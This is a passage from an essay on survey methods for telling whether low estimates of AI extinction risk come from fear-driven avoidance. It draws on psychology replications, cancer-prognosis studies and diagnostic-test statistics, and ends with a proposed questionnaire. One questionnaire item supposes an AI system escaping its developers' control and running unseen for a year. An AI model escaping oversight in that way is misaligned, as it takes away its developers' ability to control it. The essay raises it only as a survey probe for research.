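Most of the large replications concern cultural defense rather than denial. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one labs tested more than 2,200 participants. About half of the labs followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Neither set of labs found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

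Three critics, including one of the founders of terror management theory, objected that the original plan had required at least 40 people in each condition at each lab. They found a significant effect when they kept only the labs that met this requirement. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalyzed the data under 45 rules about whom to include. Under 43 rules, the data favored no effect. Under the other two, the data were only 1.5 and 1.7 times as likely if the effect was real as if it wasn't. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if every lab had the same positive one. The critics' strictest rule left 225 people, too few to tell whether there was an effect.

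Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also report a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 online in the United States.

None of this directly refutes the claim about denial, because rating an essay about America is very different from judging one's own danger. But the evidence for denial comes from the same literature, and Rife and colleagues suspect that the effects reported there are exaggerated because many studies were small and null results tended to go unpublished. A researcher who primed people with death and saw no change in their estimates of AI risk couldn't conclude that they were confident, because the prime may not have put them under any pressure.

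### Forecasts after a reminder of death

No published study appears to have measured estimates of AI risk after a mortality prime. The closest studies measured how long people expect to live, how long they expect their country to last, or whether they believe a prediction that humanity will end.

*Proximal and Distal Defense* suggests that people consciously thinking about death distort their beliefs to imply they have many years left. In *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults*, Maxfield, Solomon and colleagues (2010) tested whether a mortality prime would have this effect on 134 people aged 57 to 87. Participants wrote about either their own death or intense physical pain, and later said what age they expected to live to.

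On average, the people who had written about death expected slightly shorter lives than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Among participants aged 57 to 72, the reaction depended on neuroticism. Those who scored one standard deviation above the mean expected to live about eight years longer if they had written about death rather than pain, while those who scored one standard deviation below it expected to live about six years less. Participants aged 73 or over did not react noticeably. Opposite reactions could also cancel out in average estimates of AI risk and hide an effect.

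Maxfield and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a defense, but their study leaves room for doubt. The opposite reactions came from only about 74 people. Participants rated 80 statements about their mood and self-esteem between the prime and the question about life expectancy, and by then, according to the theory, denial should have given way to cultural defense. Neurotic people who wrote about pain expected to die considerably sooner than calm people did, and writing about death largely removed this gap. Since nobody knows how long the participants went on to live, the supposedly defensive estimates may have been the more accurate ones.

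Scott's (2019) thesis, *Awareness and Athanasia*, tested whether a reminder of death changes how long people expect their country to last. People may hope to live on through their nation, so a reminder of death should make them want to believe it will survive. In the first study, 102 students in Canada wrote about either death or dental pain, then marked how long they thought the country would exist on a line from 0 to 10,000 years. The planned analysis found no significant effect. When Scott looked only at the 57 students who identified most strongly with Canada, those who had written about death gave an average of 5,251 years, compared with 2,985 for those who had written about dental pain. A second study found longer estimates for the United States after a death reminder, but only among people who identified strongly as American and had little belief in an afterlife.

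A country can't outlast humanity, so someone who becomes more confident in Canada's long future should also think human extinction is less likely. But the Canadian result came from an exploratory analysis of a smaller sample than Scott had planned. The 2,266-year gap covered less than four centimeters on a 17-centimeter line, and few people have firm views about whether Canada will last 3,000 years or 5,000.

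In Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues' *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), participants read an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than those who didn't. This may be because believers had less to lose, but some religions also teach that the world will end, which could make the article more credible to their followers.

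The later studies in the series deal with this problem better. The researchers prompted some believers to think about symbolic immortality, meaning the ways people live on through their work, their fame or others' memories. These believers then resisted the article more than other believers did. The prompt reminded them of what would be lost if humanity ended, but presumably gave them no new evidence about whether it would. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) reports the effect in samples of 80, 144 and 74 people. In the study with 144 people, believers agreed with the article less after thinking about symbolic immortality than after thinking about either their own death or dental pain. The effect remained in the study with 74 people, which moved the end of the world 50 to 200 years into the future so that it wouldn't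 kill anyone close to the reader.

For a survey about AI, thoughts of legacy may therefore be a better source of pressure than thoughts of death. A random half of respondents could write about something they hope will outlast them before estimating the risk of extinction. The other half should describe an ordinary day in 2100, because picturing a normal future might lower anyone's estimate, avoidant or not. However, the studies by Lifshin and colleagues were small and measured agreement with an article rather than probability estimates.

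### Making the danger sound worse

Researchers can also describe the feared event as more threatening. Gold (2008), in *Unrealistic optimism and event threat*, told 148 students that a poor diet in youth could lead to a type of heart disease later in life. Some read that diet raised the risk only slightly, and others that it raised the risk a great deal. All rated their own risk and the average student's. If people reassure themselves when they are afraid, the more threatening description should have made them see themselves as safer than average by a wider margin. It did, but only when they rated their own risk first.

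Gold explains the result by motivation, but the two descriptions also contained different evidence. If diet matters a lot, a student who eats well has good reason to feel much safer than average, with no fear involved. It is hard to see why this would happen in only one order, but each combination of description and order had only about 37 students, so the effect of order could have been chance. Students who had just written down a figure for the average student may also have felt less free to choose a flattering one for themselves. An AI survey should therefore ask for the respondent's own estimate before asking what experts or other people think.

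Making an AI catastrophe sound worse without changing its probability is even harder. If the threat changes from AI killing a tenth of humanity to AI killing everyone, a calm person should lower their estimate. A detailed story about how the catastrophe unfolds could raise estimates by making it easier to imagine. A better approach would be to keep the event the same and add a paragraph about what would be lost, such as the reader's town and the children growing up there. This might still raise some estimates by making the event more vivid, so a fall would be more informative than a rise.

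Making a threat feel closer may also increase avoidance. *Dispositional and comparative optimism interact to predict avoidance* (2015) reports two studies that presented a health threat as either looming or distant. When it was looming, generally optimistic people who also thought themselves safer than others played it down more, and wanted less information about it, than generally optimistic people who didn't. A survey about AI could ask one group about a catastrophe "by the end of 2030" and another about the same date described as "about four years from now". Confident respondents should give the same answer to either wording. Comparing estimates for 2030 with estimates for 2100 wouldn't be enough, because a later deadline allows more time for a catastrophe.

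### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the largest of these tests in 2025. They designed it for a different purpose, to find out whether warnings about a future catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is doing now. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

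The catastrophe headlines made participants more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which throughout worried them more than a catastrophe did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts this as evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory. It is also evidence against the idea that most people respond to a stark warning with denial, since denial should have left their fear of a catastrophe unchanged or reduced it.

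The experiments can't rule out denial in a minority. If 60% of readers moved up one point on a scale of concern and 15% moved down one point, the average would still rise by 0.45. The headlines also changed the evidence, not only the threat. Readers who had never heard that anyone serious expected a catastrophe learned that some serious people do, and it was reasonable for them to become more concerned. Finally, someone can become more afraid of an event without thinking it more probable.

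A researcher could look for the minority by checking how many people answer "zero". If alarming headlines raised the average estimate of extinction risk but also increased the share of people answering "zero", some readers must have reacted against the warning. They may have been frightened, or annoyed by the sensational headlines. Testing an equally sensational headline about something harmless, such as a scandal over a television talent show, would help to tell fear from annoyance.

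### Self-affirmation

Reassurance has to lower the distress of thinking about a danger without suggesting that the danger is small, so "experts have this under control" would be useless. Self-affirmation avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the danger. It seemed to remove the students' extra conviction in the experiment by McGregor and colleagues, but it did not reduce don't-know answers about disease.

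Klein, Lipkus and colleagues (2010), in *Self-affirmation moderates effects of unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, came closest to separating the kinds of people this test is meant to separate. They studied people who were behind schedule for colorectal cancer screening. They compared each person's estimate of their own risk relative to other people's with the result of a risk algorithm, which let them sort participants into unrealistic optimists, realists and unrealistic pessimists.

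Everyone received feedback about their personal risk. One group also received threatening information about how their risk factors compared with other people's. Another received the same information after a self-affirmation exercise, and a control group received neither the comparison nor the exercise.

The threatening comparison made unrealistic optimists less interested in screening than the controls, as if they were avoiding the news. When they did a self-affirmation exercise first, the same comparison made them more interested than the controls. Realists and pessimists, by contrast, showed relatively little interest in screening after self-affirmation.

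Suppose two people both say that their risk of cancer is below average, and only one of them is right. Their answers look identical, as avoidant and confident answers about AI do, but if the result holds, a short writing exercise would raise one person's interest in screening and lower the other's. This study comes closer than any other described here to showing that people with the same low estimate can react differently to reassurance, depending on the reason for their estimate.

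The method depends on knowing the true risk, because people have to be sorted into optimists and realists before their reactions are compared. Otherwise, opposite reactions can cancel out. With equal numbers in each group, the overall average would not have moved if self-affirmation had raised the optimists' interest by half a point and lowered the realists' by the same amount. An algorithm did the sorting here, but no algorithm can calculate the chance of extinction from AI. A researcher could use the median expert's estimate instead, but this would label every well-informed skeptic an unrealistic optimist, and the experts may be wrong.

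Even in the cancer study, the algorithm sorted people by accuracy rather than motive. Some of the optimists may not have known their risk factors. But an uninformed person has no obvious reason to lose interest in screening after hearing bad news, so the optimists' loss of interest suggests that at least some of them were defensive. The study also measured interest in screening, not changes in risk estimates, and someone can agree to a test while still expecting good news.

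A survey about AI could group people by something other than accuracy, such as an information avoidance score collected several weeks earlier. If avoidance is lowering risk estimates, self-affirmation should raise them mainly among people with high scores. This would be a weaker test than the cancer study because the questionnaires classify individuals poorly, but the results could still contradict the prediction.

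Self-affirmation also may not suit the threat of extinction. People who have put off cancer screening may feel that they have been careless, and remembering that they are good parents or loyal friends could make this easier to admit. Hearing that AI might kill everyone threatens few people's self-image, so self-affirmation, like the test for repressors, may work better with AI researchers than with the public.

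An exercise meant to reduce defensiveness needs something for people to be defensive about. The researcher could have half the respondents write about a value they cherish and half about one that matters little to them, and then give a random half of each group a good argument that AI is dangerous. The effect of interest would be

(affirmed with argument − affirmed without) − (not affirmed with argument − not affirmed without)

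where each term is a group's average estimate. If the argument raises the average from 2% to 5% among affirmed people and from 2% to 3% among the rest, the result is two percentage points. Uninformed people should learn from the argument whether or not they are affirmed, so their learning cancels out. Self-affirmation might also make people easier to persuade of anything, however. To check for this, the researcher could give another group a deliberately bad argument. Affirmed people who accept that one too have probably become less critical rather than less defensive.

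### Offering a remedy

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, suggests another way to reduce the pressure. In the model, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. An avoidant person's risk estimate might therefore rise after they hear about a workable remedy.

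The evidence for the model is mixed. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which develops a questionnaire on fears about AI, notes that tests of the model have found no clear proof of it, but that researchers agree that perceived threat and perceived ability to cope matter in persuading people.

Li (2024), in *Is the "avoidance" group truly defensive?*, surveyed the same people twice during a public health crisis. Those who saw a high risk but had little faith in their ability to deal with it were more likely to protect themselves later, contrary to one of the model's central predictions, that such people become defensive. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that someone who feels helpless about AI is avoiding the subject.

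Li's result doesn't rule out denial among helpless people, because anyone who had already talked themselves out of the danger before the first survey would have reported a low risk and so been left out of the "avoidance" group. Denial would be easier to detect from changes in people's estimates. If it is common, people who see a high risk and feel helpless in the first survey should lower their estimates by the second more than people who see the same risk but feel able to act. This comparison would work for AI if the researchers also asked what people had read between the surveys, since some may have found good reasons to worry less.

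Describing a remedy in an experiment creates a further problem, because a remedy is also evidence that the danger is smaller. For someone who hadn't heard of it before, the overall risk should become

risk without the remedy × (1 − chance of adoption × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose a confident respondent puts the risk at 1% and then reads about a proposed treaty. If they think the treaty has a 50% chance of adoption and would remove 80% of the risk, their estimate should fall to 0.6%. An avoidant respondent's estimate might rise, so the average could stay the same.

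The researcher can avoid this problem by asking everyone how likely a catastrophe would be if governments did nothing more about AI than they do today. Reading about a proposed treaty shouldn't change a confident respondent's answer, but it may make it easier for an avoidant respondent to admit that doing nothing more would be dangerous.

People also have to believe in the remedy. Nobody can adopt a treaty alone, and advice to write to a legislator may leave some people feeling more helpless, so the researcher should ask both groups how helpless they feel. If those who read about the treaty feel just as helpless as those who didn't, reading about it hasn't reduced the pressure to avoid thinking about the danger, and unchanged estimates can't show whether anyone was avoiding it.

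## Using the indicators in an AI risk survey

No indicator identifies avoidant people well on its own, so a survey would have to combine several. Whether that works depends mainly on how often each one flags people who aren't avoidant.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a survey put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and that 200 of them are avoidant. An indicator, such as turning down an alarming article, flags 60% of the avoidant people and 25% of the others. It therefore flags 120 avoidant people and 200 others. Only 37.5% of the 320 flagged people are avoidant, so calling them all avoidant would be wrong in most cases.

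The indicator is fairly good, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4, compared with about 1.2 for don't-know answers about disease. But non-avoidant people outnumber avoidant people four to one, so a moderate error rate among the non-avoidant produces many mistaken flags. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were avoidant, 11% of the flagged people would be avoidant.

Much better tests have the same problem. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) estimated that about 1% of the cattle on a British farm had tuberculosis. A blood test detected 91% of infected animals and wrongly flagged 3.5% of healthy ones, but an animal that tested positive had only a 20% chance of being infected.

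A second indicator helps. Suppose it is as strong as the first and independent of it, meaning that avoidant people flagged by the first are no more likely than other avoidant people to be flagged by the second, and the same is true of non-avoidant people.

| Flags | Avoidant people | Others | Share avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicators | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| One indicator | 96 | 300 | 24% |
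| Neither | 32 | 450 | 7% |

A person with two flags is probably avoidant, but about two in five such people would not be. Requiring more flags makes the classification more accurate but identifies fewer avoidant people. With four independent indicators of this strength, 89% of people with all four flags would be avoidant, but they would include only 26 of the 200 avoidant people.

Real indicators are unlikely to be independent, partly because the "others" include both confident and uninformed people. Suppose there are 400 of each, and each indicator flags 10% of the confident people and 40% of the uninformed ones, which is still 25% of the others overall. Two such indicators would both flag 64 uninformed people and 4 confident ones, or 68 others instead of 50, and the share of twice-flagged people who are avoidant would fall from 59% to 51%. The second flag adds less information because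 both flags partly reflect how little the person knows about AI. In the extreme case, where the second indicator is just the first question reworded, both flag the same 320 people and the share stays at 37.5%.

### Estimating the size of the avoidant group

A researcher who can't say which individuals are avoidant may still be able to estimate how many there are. Epidemiologists do this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that corrects for a test's mistakes. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a test can flag someone. Sensitivity is the share of avoidant people that the indicator flags, and specificity is the share of others that it doesn't flag. If S is the true share of avoidant people, then

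flagged share = sensitivity × S + (1 − specificity) × (1 − S)

Solving for S gives

estimated share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the indicator flags 32% of people, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 75%. The estimate is therefore 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%, which is correct.

The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 people, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.35 increases this to about 8 points. The researcher could then say only that between 12% and 28% of the low estimators are avoidant, even with exact values for sensitivity and specificity.

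A small error in the assumed specificity distorts the estimate more. If the true specificity is 70% instead of 75%, the same flagged share of 32% implies that only about 7% of people are avoidant. If it is 80%, the estimate rises to 30%. At 65% the formula gives −12%, which is impossible. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible result is useful because it rules out that combination of error rates. Here, specificity must be at least 68%, provided the indicator works better than chance.

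Specificity could easily differ by five percentage points between surveys. It was 75% in the example because half of the non-avoidant respondents were confident and half were uninformed. If two-thirds of them were uninformed, the same indicator would flag 30% of the non-avoidant respondents, and specificity would be 70%. A researcher who tested the indicator on university students and then used it in a national poll could misjudge its specificity this way even if the question itself was sound.

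A survey can compare two groups without knowing an indicator's exact error rates. If the indicator works better than chance and has the same error rates in both groups, the group with the larger share of flagged people also has the larger share of avoidant people. Equal error rates are a reasonable assumption for randomly assigned groups that answer the same question in the same way, but a much less safe one when comparing AI researchers with the public.

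### Error rates without a known truth

Edwards and colleagues demonstrate the formula on a rapid HIV test, which was positive for 12 of 225 (5.3%) pregnant participants in an East African study. They took the test's error rates from earlier research on 253 pregnant people whose HIV status was known from a laboratory test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the earlier research included only 32 people without HIV, too few to measure specificity precisely.

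Avoidance has no equivalent of the laboratory test. Even learning the true risk of extinction wouldn't provide one, because whether an estimate is accurate doesn't show why someone gave it. Waiting until 2100 wouldn't reveal the true risk either, since humanity's survival would be consistent with estimates of both 0.1% and 20%.

Researchers could test the indicators on groups whose motives seem fairly clear. The eleven skeptics who took part in the adversarial collaboration probably included few avoidant people, so any flags among them would mostly be mistakes. But eleven people are too few to measure an error rate. An indicator that wrongly flags 20% of such people would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of flagging none of the eleven. The skeptics are also far better informed than most people who give low estimates in a poll, so the indicator would probably make more mistakes in the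 poll.

Finding a group of confirmed avoidant people is harder. People who say they used to avoid the subject, as Bengio did, have since changed their minds, and their memories may be unreliable. They may also have been easier to persuade than people who are still avoiding it. Error rates from health research wouldn't be reliable here, because a test's accuracy depends on the population that takes it, as Lewis and Torgerson stress.

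It is also unclear how far fear must lower an estimate before the estimate counts as avoidance-driven. Fear might have lowered one person's estimate from 0.6% to 0.5%, and another's from 10% to 0.5%. A researcher could count only people whose estimate would at least double without the fear, but the indicator's sensitivity would change with the cutoff. Pepe and Janes (2005) raise this objection about medical tests in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. They argue that if nobody has defined the disease, estimates of how accurately a test detects it are not well defined either.

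### What latent class models can do

Latent class analysis is a method for estimating indicators' error rates when the true classifications are unknown. It assumes that the population contains hidden groups whose members tend to answer differently from people in other groups. Under this model, if several indicators often flag the same people, that is evidence that the indicators are detecting the same hidden trait.

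The simplest version has two groups and three yes-or-no indicators. The indicators can produce eight patterns of flags, which give seven independent counts once the sample size is fixed. If the indicators are independent within each group, these counts are enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are the size of the avoidant group and the sensitivity and specificity of each indicator.

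Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, checked this method against university transcripts. They asked University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a very low grade, and deliberately made one question vague. Transcripts for 954 of them showed that 60% had received a D or an F, but only 25% to 46% admitted it, depending on the question. The model estimated 55%, closer to the true figure than the answers to any single question, and correctly identified the vague question as the worst.

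However, the model badly underestimated the error rates. Transcripts showed that 26%, 59% and 25% of the people with a low grade had failed to report it on the three questions, but the model's estimates were 2%, 45% and 1%. People who concealed a bad grade once probably concealed it again, and the model treated their consistent answers as true. It would make the same mistake with someone who consistently hid their avoidance of AI risk.

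The model can also overestimate how common a condition is. Pepe and Janes applied it to three hearing tests taken by 666 subjects whose hearing had also been measured reliably. The true share with impaired hearing was 42%, but the model's estimate was 54%. Classifying anyone who failed at least two of the tests as impaired, as the model's results suggested, would have mislabeled 42% of those with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

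With only three indicators, the data can't show whether the independence assumption is wrong. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson with 200 subjects, the estimated share with a disease was 18% if the three tests were independent and 36% if two of them were allowed to be correlated among people who had it.

Researchers can try to detect correlations if they have a fourth indicator, but the usual checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated many sets of results from four tests, two of which were correlated. Three common checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the two uncorrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time.

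More flexible models may do better. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when the model included the right correlations. When researchers didn't know which tests were correlated, the methods showed some promise in simple cases but often failed to reach a solution in complex ones. Doctors may know that two blood tests are correlated because both respond to the same antibody, but psychologists know much less about why the same person gives a short explanation and turns down an article.

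Researchers also have to interpret the groups that a latent class model finds. The people with many flags may be avoidant, uninformed or tired of the survey. Separating avoidant, confident and uninformed people would require three groups, and with three indicators, researchers would then have to estimate eleven unknown quantities from only seven counts. It would be easier to ask first what people have heard about AI risk and analyze the informed respondents separately, although this would leave out people who had avoided learning anything.

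These models are still worth using to compare questions and to see how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Researchers should report the range of estimates they get under different assumptions, even if it is very wide.

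### A possible questionnaire

The following questionnaire would combine the more promising indicators, in an order that limits how much the questions about extinction and experts can influence other answers.

| Step | Question or task | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How certain are you of your views on two subjects unrelated to AI? | Both |
| 2 | Which of these arguments about AI, described in ordinary words, have you heard? | Both |
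| 3 | What is the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100? (Odds with matching percentages, and separate options for "I don't know enough", "nobody can know" and "I'd rather not think about it") | Both |
| 4 | What are the chances of a welcome AI outcome and a harmless loss of control? | Both |
| 5 | What is the highest estimate you might reach after a week of studying the arguments? | Both |
| 6 | Why did you give your estimate, and what would raise or lower it? | Expert panel |
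| 7 | What would a typical AI expert say, and why do you differ? | Public poll |
| 8 | Would you like to read this short report? (Randomly reassuring or alarming) | Public poll |
| 9 | What is your estimate now that some of the events you named have happened? | Expert panel |

Half the respondents should answer step 4 before step 3, in case the thought of extinction changes their other answers.

The questions would need testing first. *Evaluating survey questions* reports that testing methods such as expert reviews, interviews about how people understood the questions, and latent class models often gave different results about which questions were worst. Researchers should therefore interview some respondents as well as analyze the survey answers statistically.

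### Frightening and welcome outcomes

The questions in step 4 build on the contrast between losses and gains in the pattern experiments. Doubt about AI's power should lower a person's estimates for both extinction and a cure for most cancers, while avoidance should lower only the extinction estimate.

A third outcome is meant to identify people who expect AI to be powerful but controllable. For example, respondents could estimate the chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control and runs for a year on computers they can't reach, without harming anyone. Someone who trusts developers to control AI should think this unlikely. An avoidant person has less need to give a low estimate, because nobody gets hurt.

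Three invented respondents all put the risk of extinction at 0.1%.

| Respondent | AI cures most cancers | AI escapes for a year, harmlessly | Likely explanation of the low extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2% | 1% | Doubts AI's power |
| Grace | 70% | 1% | Trusts people to control AI |
| Hana | 70% | 40% | Avoidance, or another reason |

Hana expects AI to be powerful and hard to control, so her low estimate for extinction needs another explanation. She may be avoiding a frightening thought, or she may believe that an escaped AI would have no reason to kill anyone, or that killing everyone is extremely difficult, as many of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration did. Her answers justify a follow-up question but don't show which explanation is right.

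The outcomes also have to be similar in scale. Curing most cancers is a much smaller change than the death of everyone, so a calm person should usually think it more likely. A fairer comparison would be a welcome outcome as extreme as extinction, such as AI giving everyone a healthy life of 150 years. Each respondent could estimate the chances of both welcome outcomes, since agreement between the two comparisons would be more convincing than either alone.

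Some people expect good things from technology in general. To allow for this, the survey could also ask about a pandemic caused by an engineered virus and about gene therapies that end most inherited diseases. If Hana's answers show the same large gap for biotechnology, she may just be optimistic about technology. If the gap is much larger for AI, that optimism can't fully explain it. But biotechnology frightens people as well, so an avoidant person might show a gap on both subjects.

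Harmless escape may be less comfortable to think about than it sounds. An avoidant person could see where the question is leading and give a low estimate for harmless escape too. Their answers would then look like Grace's, so the test would miss some avoidant people.

### What respondents think experts believe

A person who gives a low estimate may know that many experts are more worried, or may assume that experts agree with them. Research on cancer patients shows how to tell these cases apart. In *Determinants of Patient-Oncologist Prognostic Discordance in Advanced Cancer*, Gramling, Fiscella and colleagues (2016) asked 236 patients and their 38 oncologists how likely the patients were to live for at least two years. They also asked the patients what they thought their oncologist believed.

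Patients and oncologists chose from the same seven answers between 0% and 100%, and Gramling and colleagues counted a disagreement if a patient's answer was more than one step from the oncologist's. 161 patients disagreed with their oncologist, and 155 of them were more optimistic than the oncologist. Only 17 knew what their oncologist thought. Of the other 144, 42 said they didn't know and the rest guessed wrong.

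Most of the 155 optimists did not know that their oncologist was less optimistic. Without the question about the oncologist's view, a researcher might have concluded that all of them were rejecting bad news. Gramling and colleagues consider the patients' lack of awareness a sign of poor communication, but could not determine its cause. The patient or the oncologist may have been reluctant to discuss the prognosis, or the patient may have forgotten or misunderstood. In about half of the disagreements, the oncologist remembered discussing the prognosis completely.

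Patients may also be unaware because they don't want to know. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* surveyed 524 patients at seven Dutch hospitals, and 25% to 31% preferred not to know their prognosis, depending on the kind of estimate. Compared with patients who wanted to know, they more often gave avoidance as a reason for wanting only limited information, and more often mentioned optimism and being unable to understand the information.

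It also helps to ask people why they disagree. In *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021) asked this of the families of people with severe brain injuries. On average, 173 families put the patient's chance of recovering to independence at 54%. They thought the physician would say 42%, and the physicians actually said 33%. Families therefore knew about 12 points of the 21-point difference, and the other 9 points were a misunderstanding.

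Families who were knowingly more hopeful often mentioned faith in God or the patient's strength. Some thought optimism itself would help the patient. Others pointed out that the outcome was uncertain, which was reasonable so soon after the injury. Physicians tended to rate the understanding of knowingly more hopeful families as poor, but their ratings were not significantly related to whether a family had misunderstood them. People worried about AI could similarly mistake informed disagreement for ignorance.

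An AI risk survey could ask respondents to guess the median AI researcher's estimate, then compare their guesses with a real survey of researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Someone who says 0.1% but guesses that researchers would say about 5% knows they disagree. They may be a confident skeptic, or they may be dismissing the experts because agreeing would be frightening, so the survey would also need to ask why they disagree. If they guess that researchers would also say 0.1%, they are unaware of the disagreement and may be uninformed.

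The researcher could then tell a random half of the unaware respondents the true figure and ask everyone for a new estimate. Uninformed people should usually raise theirs, because the figure is news to them. People who had been avoiding the subject may find a reason to ignore it. People who don't think AI researchers are good judges of extinction risk could also calmly ignore it, so the researcher should ask respondents beforehand how much they trust AI researchers on this question.

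The comparison with medicine is limited. A patient has one oncologist, who has examined them and seen many similar cases, while AI researchers disagree enormously and none of them has seen human extinction. The question should therefore name a particular survey of AI researchers and ask for its median, since "what experts believe" is too vague. Respondents who know the median needn't accept it, and Gramling and colleagues didn't assume that the oncologists were right either.

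### Public polls and expert panels

A public poll can question thousands of people, but only for a few minutes each. It suits short questions and randomized experiments, which need large samples to detect small effects. It is also the only way to estimate how common avoidance is in the population. Dreksler and colleagues showed that the same questionnaire can work for AI researchers and the public. They also asked both groups to guess how their own group would answer, so a version of step 7 is practical with researchers too.

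Half of the forecast questions in that survey asked for the year by which AI systems would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having subjective experience, and "never" was not an option. Asking about extinction in this way would force skeptics to name a date, and their low estimates would not appear in the data.

An expert panel can spend hours on the subject and return to it over several years. Its members can break their estimates into steps, name the events that would change their minds and respond to an interviewer who challenges them. They should answer anonymously, because many work in AI and may have professional reasons for giving a particular number.

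A small panel can't estimate the size of the avoidant group, though. With 50 low estimators and the indicator from the first example, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 37 percentage points, even if the indicator's error rates were known exactly. Panels are better for studying how individuals reason, while polls are better for comparing groups.

### High estimates have motives too

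Anyone who attributes low estimates to fear should expect others to attribute high estimates to personal motives too. Critics point out that AI safety researchers gain income and status if people believe the risk is high. Defenders reply that AI developers gain far more if people believe it is low, and that few people choose AI safety to get rich. Both arguments are easy to make because almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. The same arguments could be made, with little change, about nuclear war or climate change.

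Career choice doesn't settle this either, because it may explain both the high estimates among AI safety researchers and the low estimates in other fields. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, which leaves fewer of them in other fields.

A survey should therefore apply the same tests to people with high estimates as to people with low ones. It could offer an alarming report to those with low estimates and a reassuring one to those with high estimates, and record who chooses to read it. In the matched questions, a person who gives 40% to extinction and 1% to AI curing most cancers should have to explain the difference as much as Hana does. Coders should judge the reasons without seeing the estimates, although the reasons will often reveal whether a person's estimate is high or low.

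If the tests flagged 32% of low estimators and only 15% of high estimators, this would be some evidence that low estimates involve more motivated thinking, provided the tests are wrong equally often in both groups. They may not be, because people with high estimates are usually more interested in AI and so will less often turn down a report out of boredom. Having skeptics and worried people design the tests together would make it harder for either side to choose questions that favor it. They should also agree beforehand on what results would count against avoidance.

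These tests don't justify dismissing a particular skeptic in a debate. If 4% of the people who volunteer to defend their estimates are avoidant, a skeptic flagged by both indicators in the first example would have only about a 19% chance of being avoidant.

Even a correct diagnosis of avoidance would not show that the person's estimate is wrong. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A nervous passenger may find the thought of a crash unbearable and so believe that the plane won't crash, and that belief will almost always be right.

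Motives can still affect how much weight an estimate deserves. If someone would have said 0.1% whatever the evidence was, their answer isn't evidence about the risk, and we should ignore it rather than count it as evidence of danger. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts put the risk below 1%, and that we somehow learn that ten of them did so out of fear. Removing those ten estimates would move the median from about the 50th-lowest of the original hundred to about the 55th, which might be almost the same number. We would also have to remove any high estimates given out of fear or self-interest. And if one of the ten had given a good argument that extinction is hard to bring about, we would still need to answer it.
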